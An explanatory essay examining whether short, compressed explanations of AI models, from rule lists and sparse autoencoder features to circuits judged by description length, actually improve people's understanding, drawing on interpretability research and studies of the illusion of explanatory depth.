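# Do people understand short explanations of AI systems better?

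## What it means to compress an explanation and to understand one

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produces the outputs it does. Most current models are neural networks, which are made of simple arithmetic units joined by weighted connections. Training sets the weights, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what each is for. The field that tries to work this out is called interpretability or explainable AI. A full list of the weights, or a log of every output the model ever produced, would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone much, so researchers compress. A compressed explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that is much shorter than the model or the record of its behaviour. Many researchers aim for the shortest one that is still accurate. Only experiments can settle whether people understand more or decide better with such an account.

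### The forms an explanation can take

The simplest form of explanation is a list of rules. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used lists in which each line pairs a condition with an outcome, and the reader scans down to find the line that applies. Length here means the number of lines and the number of terms in each.

A list of influential inputs scores each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a point on a curve) by how much it contributed to the output. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, points out that such scores identify which inputs matter but not what the model does with them. It adds that different scoring methods can give substantially different results for the same prediction.

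Labelled features describe something inside the model. At each layer a language model turns the text into long rows of numbers, its activations, and on the usual account a single number in the row often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many numbers at once. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. An encoder turns the activations h into a much longer row z, nearly all zeros, and a decoder D rebuilds the activations from z. In the standard version training minimises

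‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖h − D(z)‖² is the error in the rebuilt activations, ‖z‖₁ is the total activity in z, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparseness. Someone, often another language model, then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives it a name.

Researchers can also explain activations in prose instead of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or true to the model, so researchers need to check both separately.

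### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

The last form, the circuit, is part of a network, which can be drawn as points joined by arrows. Numbers enter on the left, one group for each symbol of the text. Each point combines the numbers that arrive along its arrows and sends a result onward, and a probability for every possible next symbol comes out at the right-hand edge. A circuit is a subset of those points and arrows that, according to the people who found it, carries out one behaviour.

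Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a circuit small enough to describe in full. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves few arrows to trace. One task was to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 points and 9 arrows. In an early layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive on the double mark and negative on the single. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first neuron's value to locate the opening mark and copies the second's value to the position where the text has to close. The sign of that copied value determines which mark the model outputs.

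Gao and colleagues used ablation to check whether the model needed the rest of the network for the task. Ablation means switching off or replacing parts of a network to see what depends on them. They froze every point outside the circuit at its average value over the training data, and the model still did the task. When they ablated only the circuit's few points, performance dropped sharply.

Such tests measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes or outputs. A faithfulness score depends on the replacement values used in the ablation, and there is no agreed standard for choosing them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) substitutes activations from a deliberately altered input, and mentions other work that used averages or zeros. Gao and colleagues call averaging an imperfect test, and treat circuit size as only a proxy for how well a person could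 understand the circuit. Most circuits are also less tidy than theirs. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and note that many behaviours run along several redundant pathways.

A circuit is minimal if removing any part of it destroys the behaviour it is meant to explain. It need not be the smallest circuit that produces the behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality, from a weak one that requires only a single indispensable component to a strong one that requires the circuit to have the fewest components of any faithful circuit in the model. Researchers often also want a circuit to be complete, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines as including every component the model uses for the behaviour. The two aims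 can conflict. A backup component that takes over only when another fails belongs in a complete circuit, but a researcher who removes parts one at a time would see no change without it and discard it.

Small circuits are attractive partly because researchers can test them more thoroughly. Circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections, according to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), but 5% of a large model is still a lot of connections. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) points out that a circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 possible subsets, so a researcher can test every one, while a circuit with 400 connections has 2⁴⁰⁰, which is far too many to test. This is a good reason for researchers to want fewer parts, but it doesn't show whether a person who reads the resulting circuit will understand the model.

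### Four things people call understanding

"Understanding an explanation" can mean liking it, feeling that one understands the model, being able to predict what the model will do, or making better decisions about the model. Studies that report on "understanding" often measure only one of these.

Liking is the easiest to measure. Narayanan and colleagues showed people a rule list, a situation and a recommendation, asked whether the recommendation followed from the rules, and then had them rate the explanation from one to ten. They recorded accuracy and response time separately. Longer lists slowed people down and earned lower ratings but had much less effect on accuracy, so ratings alone would have overstated how much the extra length hurt people's ability to answer correctly.

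Felt understanding is how well people say they understand something. Researchers usually measure it by asking for agreement with statements such as "I understand how the AI works". In practice, it is hard to separate from liking the explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people five statements about an explanation's quality, and the answers correlated with each other at between .65 and .83. Felt understanding and liking are still distinct, because a person can enjoy a tidy explanation while knowing that they did not follow it.

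Tested understanding is how well people do on tasks that require understanding. The most common task is simulation, in which a person uses the explanation to predict the model's output on a new input. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, a 2026 study of explanations for a bird classifier, participants succeeded when they picked the same species as the model, so someone who named the bird correctly failed the trial if the model had misnamed it. Participants rated their confidence on a separate scale.

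Running such studies with people is slow, so some researchers now use language models as the predictors instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that a language model can work out the answer without using the explanation. A high score is then no evidence that the model learned anything from the explanation, let alone that a person would.

Baer and colleagues show how much felt and tested understanding can differ. Their participants saw curves with a highlighted region and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each curve A or B. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then did 20 without. In one group the highlight covered exactly the region that determined the label. In others it was shifted sideways, with as little as 55% overlap. With exact highlights, people predicted 69% of the labels correctly, and 59% of them agreed that they understood how the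 AI works. With 55% overlap, they predicted 52.5% correctly, barely better than chance, and 37% still agreed that they understood it.

Accurate prediction did not guarantee insight either. Of the 23 people who got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right with exact highlights, 12 could name the pattern behind the labels, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported none. This may be partly because the shape of a curve is hard to put into words. Every participant received some explanation, so the study does not show how people would have done without one.

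That missing comparison matters for simulation in general. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's usefulness for prediction as the chance of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the chance without it. They define its usefulness for debugging the same way, as the chance that a person fixes an error with the explanation minus the chance without it.

Debugging already belongs to the fourth meaning, better decisions. An oversight decision is a choice by someone responsible for an AI system, such as whether to accept an output, release a model or investigate it. To measure how an explanation affects such choices, a researcher has to know which choice was right and compare people who had the explanation with similar people who did not. This takes the most work of the four measurements and is the closest to what explanations are for. Similarly, Narayanan and colleagues say that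 tasks drawing on facts about the world beyond the explanation are what researchers ultimately care about, but are harder to test well. Simulation is at best a step toward measuring better decisions, because someone may be able to predict everything a model does and still not know whether to release it.

### An invented example: two explanations of a loan model

In a made-up example, a bank's model approved 700 of 1,000 past loan applications and refused the rest. One explanation of the model has three rules: refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year, refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and approve everyone else. These rules match 90% of the model's decisions. Another explanation adds nine more rules to these three, mostly exceptions, and matches 99%.

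Both figures measure how closely the rules match the model's outputs, not whether the model computes anything like the rules. The model might be using postcodes that correlate with debt, in which case even the twelve-rule list would be a poor description of how the model works, though it predicts the outputs well.

Loan officers who see both lists will probably prefer the short one. But they could say they understand the model better from the long one, since twelve lines look thorough even to someone who skimmed them.

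Which explanation helps people predict the model better depends on how carefully they read. Suppose an officer applies the three rules correctly 98% of the time, and each mistake reverses the answer. The officer then agrees with the model in 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 of cases, or about 88%. Twelve rules with interacting exceptions are easier to get wrong. If a hurried officer applies them correctly 85% of the time, agreement is 0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.01, or about 84%, so the less faithful explanation gives better predictions. If the same officer has an hour and a pencil and applies the twelve rules correctly 97% of the time, agreement rises to 96%. The twelve rules exceed the three rules' 88% agreement once the officer applies them correctly more than about 89% of the time. For comparison, an officer with no explanation could score 70% by answering "approve" every time.

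Now suppose the bank must decide whether to keep the model. Of the 100 decisions that the three rules get wrong, 60 are refusals of people who had recently moved house, and bank policy does not allow refusal on those grounds. The ninth rule on the long list is "refuse anyone at their address for less than six months", so an officer with that list can spot the fault and stop the model, while an officer with only the short list would not notice it. If the fault were in the debt threshold instead, both lists would contain it, and it would be easier to spot on the short one. If it were among the ten decisions that even the long list gets wrong, neither list would reveal it.

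There are three main views of cases like this. The first is that compression makes understanding possible, because a person can reason only with an account small enough to hold in mind. On this view, a good explanation has a low description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down and to correct what it gets wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reflects part of this outlook in treating minimality as a way to encourage simplicity in accounts of circuits. The second view is that short explanations often produce only the feeling of understanding, because people overrate their grasp of how something works until they have to explain it (psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth). The third view values an explanation by what it adds to a decision, regardless of its brevity or the feeling it produces. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has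 a similar priority. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has turned from fully explaining how models work towards research likely to affect safety work within 18 months. The three views differ mainly over the 100 decisions that the three rules get wrong. Defenders of compression would accept these errors if the corrections took more bits than they saved, sceptics see them as the cases where a confident reader goes astray, and supporters of the decision-based view think they matter only if someone would act differently on learning of them. The views also differ on what counts as evidence. Good simulation scores would largely satisfy the first two camps, but the third would still ask whether anyone had made a better choice.

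## The case for the shortest accurate description

Some supporters of short explanations think that understanding something means holding a compressed account of it and being able to unpack it. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, compares a logician with students who have just crammed for an exam. The students may be able to recite more facts than the logician, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that the logician never memorised. But the logician remembers a few basic facts and rules and can rebuild the derivation from them, while a student who memorised it by rote is lost after forgetting a single step. Wilkenfeld takes the ability to rebuild it to be what understanding is, not just a result of understanding.

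Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than another if the first can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. What counts as useful depends on the context, so knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't count towards understanding logic. The person must also be able to unpack the description. A computer could compress a proof by exploiting repeated strings of symbols, but hardly anyone could rebuild the proof from the compressed version, so Wilkenfeld doesn't treat this compression as understanding.

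A critic could object that only usefulness matters in this definition and that compression adds nothing. Wilkenfeld answers that understanding has to carry over to new cases, so it depends on how much a person can produce from how little they have stored, which is a matter of compression. Compression also guards against overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for patterns. Wilkenfeld's example is a set of 22 noisy points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree curve can pass closer to those points, but the quadratic predicts new ones better. Wilkenfeld concedes that the tenth-degree curve would give more understanding to someone who cared only about those 22 points.

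Wilkenfeld acknowledges that the argument rests mainly on intuitions about cases like these. A later proposal, *Compressing Graphs*, also links understanding to compression, but it uses a graph to represent what a person understands, in order to capture how the pieces fit together.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the idea to neural networks. A network can do well on new inputs only if it has picked up regularities in its training data, and a regularity is whatever makes a shorter description possible. For example, the positions of an ideal pendulum over time reduce to one equation and a starting point, while random noise has no description much shorter than itself. So a network that generalises should contain something to compress. It doesn't follow that people could understand the compressed description,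 and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that zipping a file doesn't obviously make its contents easier to understand. They treat the claim that people could understand it as a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they think trying to explain networks through their internal parts is hopeless if the conjecture is false.

They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, so for them, too, matching the model's outputs is not enough.

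The same two researchers give a more practical argument in *Evaluating Explanations*. Two teams had analysed the same algorithmic task and arrived at mechanisms that contradict each other, though both appeared valid. Researchers need some ground for choosing in such cases, and the paper argues that simplicity is one because, other things equal, a simpler explanation is more likely to be true. It also proposes a test for explanations that someone has patched to fit awkward data. An explanation E passes if no small edit to it would raise

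log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. A patch has to improve the fit by more than it adds in complexity.

### Evidence from how people learn concepts

The view also has some support from cognitive science. The psychologist Nick Chater argued in *Reconciling Simplicity and Likelihood Principles in Perceptual Organization* (1996) that two old theories of perception are equivalent. In one, people see the simplest arrangement compatible with what reaches their eyes, and in the other, they see the most probable one. In an efficient code, something with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an arrangement with a probability of 1 in 8 takes 3 bits and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. The arrangement with the shortest description is therefore also the most probable. Chater's simplicity principle is that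 the mind looks for the shortest description of what it encounters. He and Paul Vitányi later proposed it as a unifying principle for cognitive science.

Jacob Feldman tested a version of this in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000). Participants learned categories of 41 logically distinct types, each defined by a combination of yes-or-no features. For each type, Feldman looked for the shortest formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not", and counted how many times features appear in it. The count is one for "red" and four for "red or square but not both", which this notation expresses as "(red and not square) or (square and not red)". The difficulty of learning a category rose in direct proportion to the count.

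This is good evidence that description length matters to human learning. But Feldman's participants had to work out each category from sorted examples, while someone reading an explanation of a model only has to follow and use a pattern that a researcher has already found. The features in the experiment were also few and easy to see, whereas the parts of a neural network have no names.

### The two-part code

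Anyone who compares explanations by length has to charge for errors, or the best explanation of every model would be a single word. The minimum description length principle does this by adding two costs:

L(H) + L(D|H)

H is a hypothesis, here the explanation, and D is the data, here the record of the model's outputs. L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation, and L(D|H) is the number needed to correct its errors. For example, a sender might have the full record and a receiver only the inputs. The sender transmits the explanation, followed by a list of the cases where it fails. If every output is a yes or a no, the receiver only needs to know which cases to flip.

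Suppose one rule takes 40 bits to write down and gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, while a more detailed rule takes 120 bits and gets 1 in 100 wrong. Identifying one case among 100 takes log₂(100), or about 6.64 bits. With 1,000 cases and the same error rates, each rule has ten times as many exceptions, and identifying each one takes log₂(1,000), or about 9.97 bits.

| Cases | Rule | Exceptions | Bits for exceptions | Total bits |
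|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 bits | 10 | 66 | 106 |
| 100 | 120 bits | 1 | 7 | 127 |
| 1,000 | 40 bits | 100 | 997 | 1,037 |
| 1,000 | 120 bits | 10 | 100 | 220 |

The 40-bit rule gives the shorter description of 100 cases. Beyond about 127 cases, the 120-bit rule gives the shorter description, and at 1,000 cases it is far shorter. The sender writes the rule only once, but the number of exceptions grows with the record, so a longer record justifies a longer rule.

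The shortest description in this sense can therefore still be long. For a model in daily use, which can produce millions of outputs, the principle could favour an explanation that nobody could hold in mind. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting a minimum level of faithfulness and looking for the least complex explanation that reaches it. A minimum of 90% agreement would select the 40-bit rule however many cases there are, while a minimum of 95% would select the 120-bit rule. Both methods still require someone to decide how errors count, and the simple code above treats a trivial slip the same as an unlawful refusal.

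### Pruning a network to a circuit

Circuit research applies the same reasoning to the parts of a network. Researchers keep as few parts as possible and measure what goes wrong. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The model was given unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one of them, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text breaks off as John gives a drink to somebody. The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A person could do the task with a short rule, which is to find the names, drop any that occurs twice and give the one that is left.

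The researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sends along a particular path with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, that path mattered. Three heads near the end of the model copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. Four others keep these three from attending to "John", and those four depend on earlier heads that detect that "John" is repeated. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and its main groups closely match the three steps of the rule.

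Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit against the whole model in three ways. They scored performance by how much more strongly the model favours the right name than the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. To test faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values. The whole model scored 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The circuit came within 0.46 of that score, achieving 87% of the model's performance.

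A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, for instance if it includes only one of two identical mechanisms. The test for completeness therefore removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, and asks whether

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

stays small for every possible K. The researchers had good reason to check. When they removed all three name-copying heads, performance fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. They added these to the circuit. There were too many possible sets to try them all, so they sampled. The gap was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. So the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

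The minimality test was meant to find superfluous heads. A head passed if removing it noticeably changed the score after some other set of heads had already been removed. All 26 passed, although removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of its original value. This test is looser than strict minimality, because a backup head passes even though the model does fine without it when the main heads are working.

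Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups and two heads that make the right answer less likely. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it was at least as faithful as the larger circuit with half the parts, but it did much worse on the easier completeness tests. The 13 heads are enough if the record D covers only the model's normal behaviour, but the description needs the backups if D also covers what happens when parts of the model fail.

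The researchers also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this without the circuit. These averages can hide how poorly a model does on the sentences it gets wrong. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, GPT-2 Small failed on about a fifth of the task's sentences.

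Nobody can be sure that a circuit found in this way is the smallest one, so "the shortest accurate description" of a network usually means the shortest one that a search method has found. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the search for small circuits are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Using shallower networks doesn't make these searches easy, and in many cases even finding an approximately smallest circuit is intractable. The proofs concern the worst case and a basic type of network, the multi-layer perceptron, which also forms part of language models. Researchers can efficiently find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable, but may also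 contain any number of superfluous ones.

### Training models to have small circuits

If small circuits are hard to find in ordinary networks, researchers can train networks that have smaller ones. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with the sparse models that produced the 12-point circuit for closing quotation marks. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they then trained an on-off switch for every point in the network to minimise the sum of the task error and the circuit's size. This sum has the same form as the two-part code. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with equal overall performance.

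One of these circuits gives the compression view perhaps its best evidence from neural networks, because a short account of its mechanism led to a correct prediction about inputs outside the original task. The circuit closes a list in Python code with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later attention head checks whether the average is high enough for two. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

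The researchers made the prediction themselves, though, after roughly a day's work on the circuit. They had picked the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple. Their account of the bracket circuit is also short partly because they chose to leave out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have more than 1,200 connections to the rest of the network.

The sparse models that yield small circuits also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. To try to get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. They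 call this result preliminary and acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description captures. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### Features and weights chosen by length

Standard sparse autoencoders reward having few active features, on the assumption that fewer features are easier to understand. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that researchers should minimise description length instead. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and it takes B bits to record how strongly each one is active, then the cost of describing one activation is at most about

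L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

Identifying one feature in a dictionary of D features takes log₂ D bits. A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features but requires more bits to identify each one, so neither a very small nor a very large dictionary gives the shortest description.

For a published GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 of its 25,000 features active and 7 bits for each strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the model's 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would have only one feature active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but its own formula gives only about 2,006, which is more than the autoencoder needs but less than the raw numbers need. The 1,405 bits don't include those needed to correct the autoencoder's errors. It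 recovers 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two methods are exact.

Description length and sparseness can disagree about which features to use. Suppose "bird" and "blue" each apply to 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An autoencoder could have one feature for each, or it could have three, for blue birds, other birds and other blue things. Three features are sparser, with 0.19 active on average compared with 0.20. But an on-off feature that is active with probability p costs

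−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which comes to 0.94 bits for the pair and 0.95 for the three. By description length, the pair is slightly better. Now suppose that nearly all birds are blue, so that both apply to 9% of inputs and each applies alone to 1%. The pair still costs 0.94 bits but the three cost only 0.60, and the separate feature for blue birds is worth having. This seems sensible, since people also tend to coin a word for a combination once it comes up often enough.

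Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The features in the shortest description looked like pen strokes that could occur in several digits. Sparser autoencoders had features that looked like whole memorised digits, and denser ones had small fragments. Most people would probably choose strokes too, but the researchers relied on their own inspection of the features. They also required that a reader be able to understand each feature separately and then add the meanings together. This doesn't follow from shortness, but without it the reader of a dictionary of 25,000 features might have to think about more than 300 million pairs.

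Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply the principle to a model's weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the full list of weights θ into components P₁, P₂ and so on, each as long as the original list. They don't analyse the model neuron by neuron because a single stored fact, such as that the sky is blue, may be spread over many neurons in several layers. Training minimises three quantities.

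The faithfulness term is the average squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. It is stricter than faithfulness for circuits, since networks with different weights can behave identically. For the minimality term, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output on a given input, runs the network with only the top few, and penalises any difference from the original output. Minimality here means that few components are needed for each input, not that each one is indispensable. The simplicity term is

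Σ |λ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1

summed over the singular values λ of every weight matrix in the active components. These values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions. The penalty pushes most of them towards zero, which leaves components that do little and sit in few layers.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. Such a test can show whether a short description is the right one, which is almost never possible with a real language model. The researchers say scaling the method beyond toy networks remains a challenge.

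### Length depends on the code

The main objection to all these methods is that a description's length depends on the code it is written in, and a description that is short in a machine's code may be long for a person. The choice of code can even change which of the two rules from the worked example gives the shorter total description. With 200 cases and the same error rates, the total is 193 bits for the 40-bit rule and 135 for the 120-bit rule. But listing exceptions one by one uses extra bits to record their order, which doesn't matter. The sender and receiver could instead agree in advance on a numbered catalogue of every possible set of 20 exceptions among 200 cases, and the sender could transmit one catalogue number. With the same rules and data, the total is then 130 bits for the 40-bit rule and 134 for the 120-bit rule, so the 40-bit rule gives the shorter description.

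Wilkenfeld says that the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data rich enough. The mathematical reason is that any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other with a translation program, so the shortest descriptions of the same data in two languages differ in length by at most the length of that program. This difference is negligible for a very large dataset. But an explanation that a person can hold in mind may take only a few hundred bits, and the translation program could easily be longer. For a human reader, the translation program corresponds to everything they would have to learn before the explanation made sense.

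Feldman's result also depends on a choice of code. For example, one category contains the things that have an odd number of three given features. Its shortest formula in Feldman's notation mentions features ten times, but three mentions are enough in a notation with a symbol for "one or the other but not both". People find this category very hard to learn, which fits the count of ten. Feldman's experiments are therefore evidence about which code people use, but they don't show that people find an explanation easy whenever it is short in some code.

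In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) explain an image classifier's decision by finding a small set of pixels that is enough to produce it, and they describe the results as human-readable. Penalising only the number of pixels often left scattered specks, so they added a second penalty to favour smooth, connected regions, giving up some brevity for a picture that people could recognise.

Gauderis and colleagues, who defend compression, give the clearest treatment of the problem. They split the length of an explanation into representation complexity, which is the length needed to describe the model's parts and how they connect, and interpretation complexity, which is the length needed to relate those parts to concepts the reader has. Rewriting a model in a shorter form improves the explanation only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation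 complexity. If a rewrite removes 300 bits from the description of the parts but the new parts take 400 more bits to explain, the whole explanation is 100 bits longer. They note that researchers have made most of their progress on representation, which a computer can measure without asking people.

Gauderis and colleagues also prove that a shorter description can never be harder to interpret if the code gives shorter descriptions to models whose parts are easier for the reader to interpret. This is a fair reply to the objection in principle, but someone has to find out what readers find easy. They cite results such as those of Gao and colleagues and Braun and colleagues as reasons to think that compression often works anyway. They add that standard complexity measures are a poor model of human readers because they assume unlimited computing power.

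*Evaluating Explanations* takes the reader into account by measuring length relative to background theory, so that whatever is already in the background adds no length. It also describes three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits it takes to write down, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These can rank the same explanations differently. For example, counting things treats a very complicated part and a trivial part as equals. The paper concludes that how to measure simplicity in this field is still an open question. One method it favours, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain level, and measures simplicity by how little computing the proof takes. This method avoids human judgement altogether, and a computer can check the proof whether or not anyone understands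 it.

None of the main papers on circuits, features and weights reports testing its explanations on people other than the researchers. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit with ablations and specially written sentences, Ayonrinde and colleagues inspected their features by eye, and Braun and colleagues compared their components with mechanisms they already knew. Gao and colleagues came closest by using an explanation to predict a new error, but they had written that explanation themselves. Of the work described here, only Feldman's had outside participants, and they were learning categories of simple objects.

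## The case that a short explanation creates a false sense of understanding

When researchers judge that a circuit or a set of features makes sense, they are relying on a feeling of understanding. Sceptics think this feeling is unreliable. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that it often doesn't match real understanding, and that scientists may be no better than anyone else at noticing the mismatch. *The Flatland Fallacy*, a critique of research practice in psychology, argues that simplicity is partly responsible, because a simplistic explanation can leave people believing they understand something complicated.

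Plenty of evidence shows that people overrate how well they understand mechanisms. The claim that short explanations make this problem worse is harder to establish, because few experiments compare a short explanation with a long one.

### The original experiments

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They taught participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how a burglar would pick a lock, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding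 again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain these things than before. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an effect size of 0.49 for two of the studies, a moderate drop of about half a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating afterwards would be lower than about 69% of the ratings beforehand. Most participants still thought they knew something.

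Rozenblit and Keil ran twelve studies. The first six established the illusion of understanding. In one of these, warning participants that a test was coming reduced the illusion but didn't remove it. The next four studies tested other kinds of knowledge. The illusion appeared for natural phenomena, such as tides and earthquakes, but was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capitals, and for stories, such as film plots. It was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) note in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. The last two studies examined what makes people overconfident.

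The effect is specific to explaining how things work, so general overconfidence, or a loss of confidence under questioning, does not fully account for it. If the same contrast holds for AI, the form of an explanation may matter more than its length. People judge their knowledge of procedures fairly well, and a loan officer who scans a rule list until a line applies is following a procedure. People are worst at judging their knowledge of mechanisms, such as the one a circuit describes.

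### Naming the parts

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), a study of AI explanations, describes four causes that Rozenblit and Keil suggested for the illusion. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, so they don't notice when theirs falls short. They also get less practice at explaining complicated things than at recalling facts or carrying out procedures, which they do every day. And they mistake the ability to name a thing's parts for knowledge of how it works. Complicated things usually have parts within parts, and someone who can describe the top level tends to assume that they understand the levels below.

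The last of these is the most worrying for circuit research, because a labelled circuit seems especially likely to cause it. A reader can learn in a minute what the main groups of heads in Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 Small circuit do, and repeat it to others, without knowing how a head detects a repeated name. The reader would also have no reason to suspect that backup heads take over when the main ones fail.

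Readers are even more likely to make this mistake with labelled features, because they may see only a name and a few example passages. The label "deception", for example, suggests what kind of text activates a feature, but not what the model does when the feature is active. This is an inference from the psychology, though, since Chromik and colleagues tested heatmaps, not circuits or features.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) asked 329 students to rate how well they understood 41 devices. Half saw a picture of each device intact, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with its hood open or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for intact devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for every device except the spray bottle, where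 there was almost no difference.

Zemla and Corral propose that people often answer an easier question than the one they were asked. They know how to use a pen, so they say they understand how it works, and seeing its parts reminds them that the question is about its mechanism. In a second experiment without pictures, students answered true-or-false questions about either how devices work inside or what they are for. The questions about mechanism led to lower ratings of understanding, even though the students never found out which answers were right.

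A circuit diagram might therefore make people more modest about what they understand, especially if it shows hundreds of arrows. But a circuit diagram differs from a photograph of a dismantled stapler because researchers give each of its parts a name and a role. A small circuit may also look simple enough to make people confident. Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding higher for devices with mostly visible parts, such as bicycles. Zemla and Corral note that these devices also tend to have fewer parts, so either visibility or simplicity could explain the ratings. Their own experiments measured only how well people felt they understood, not how accurate those feelings were.

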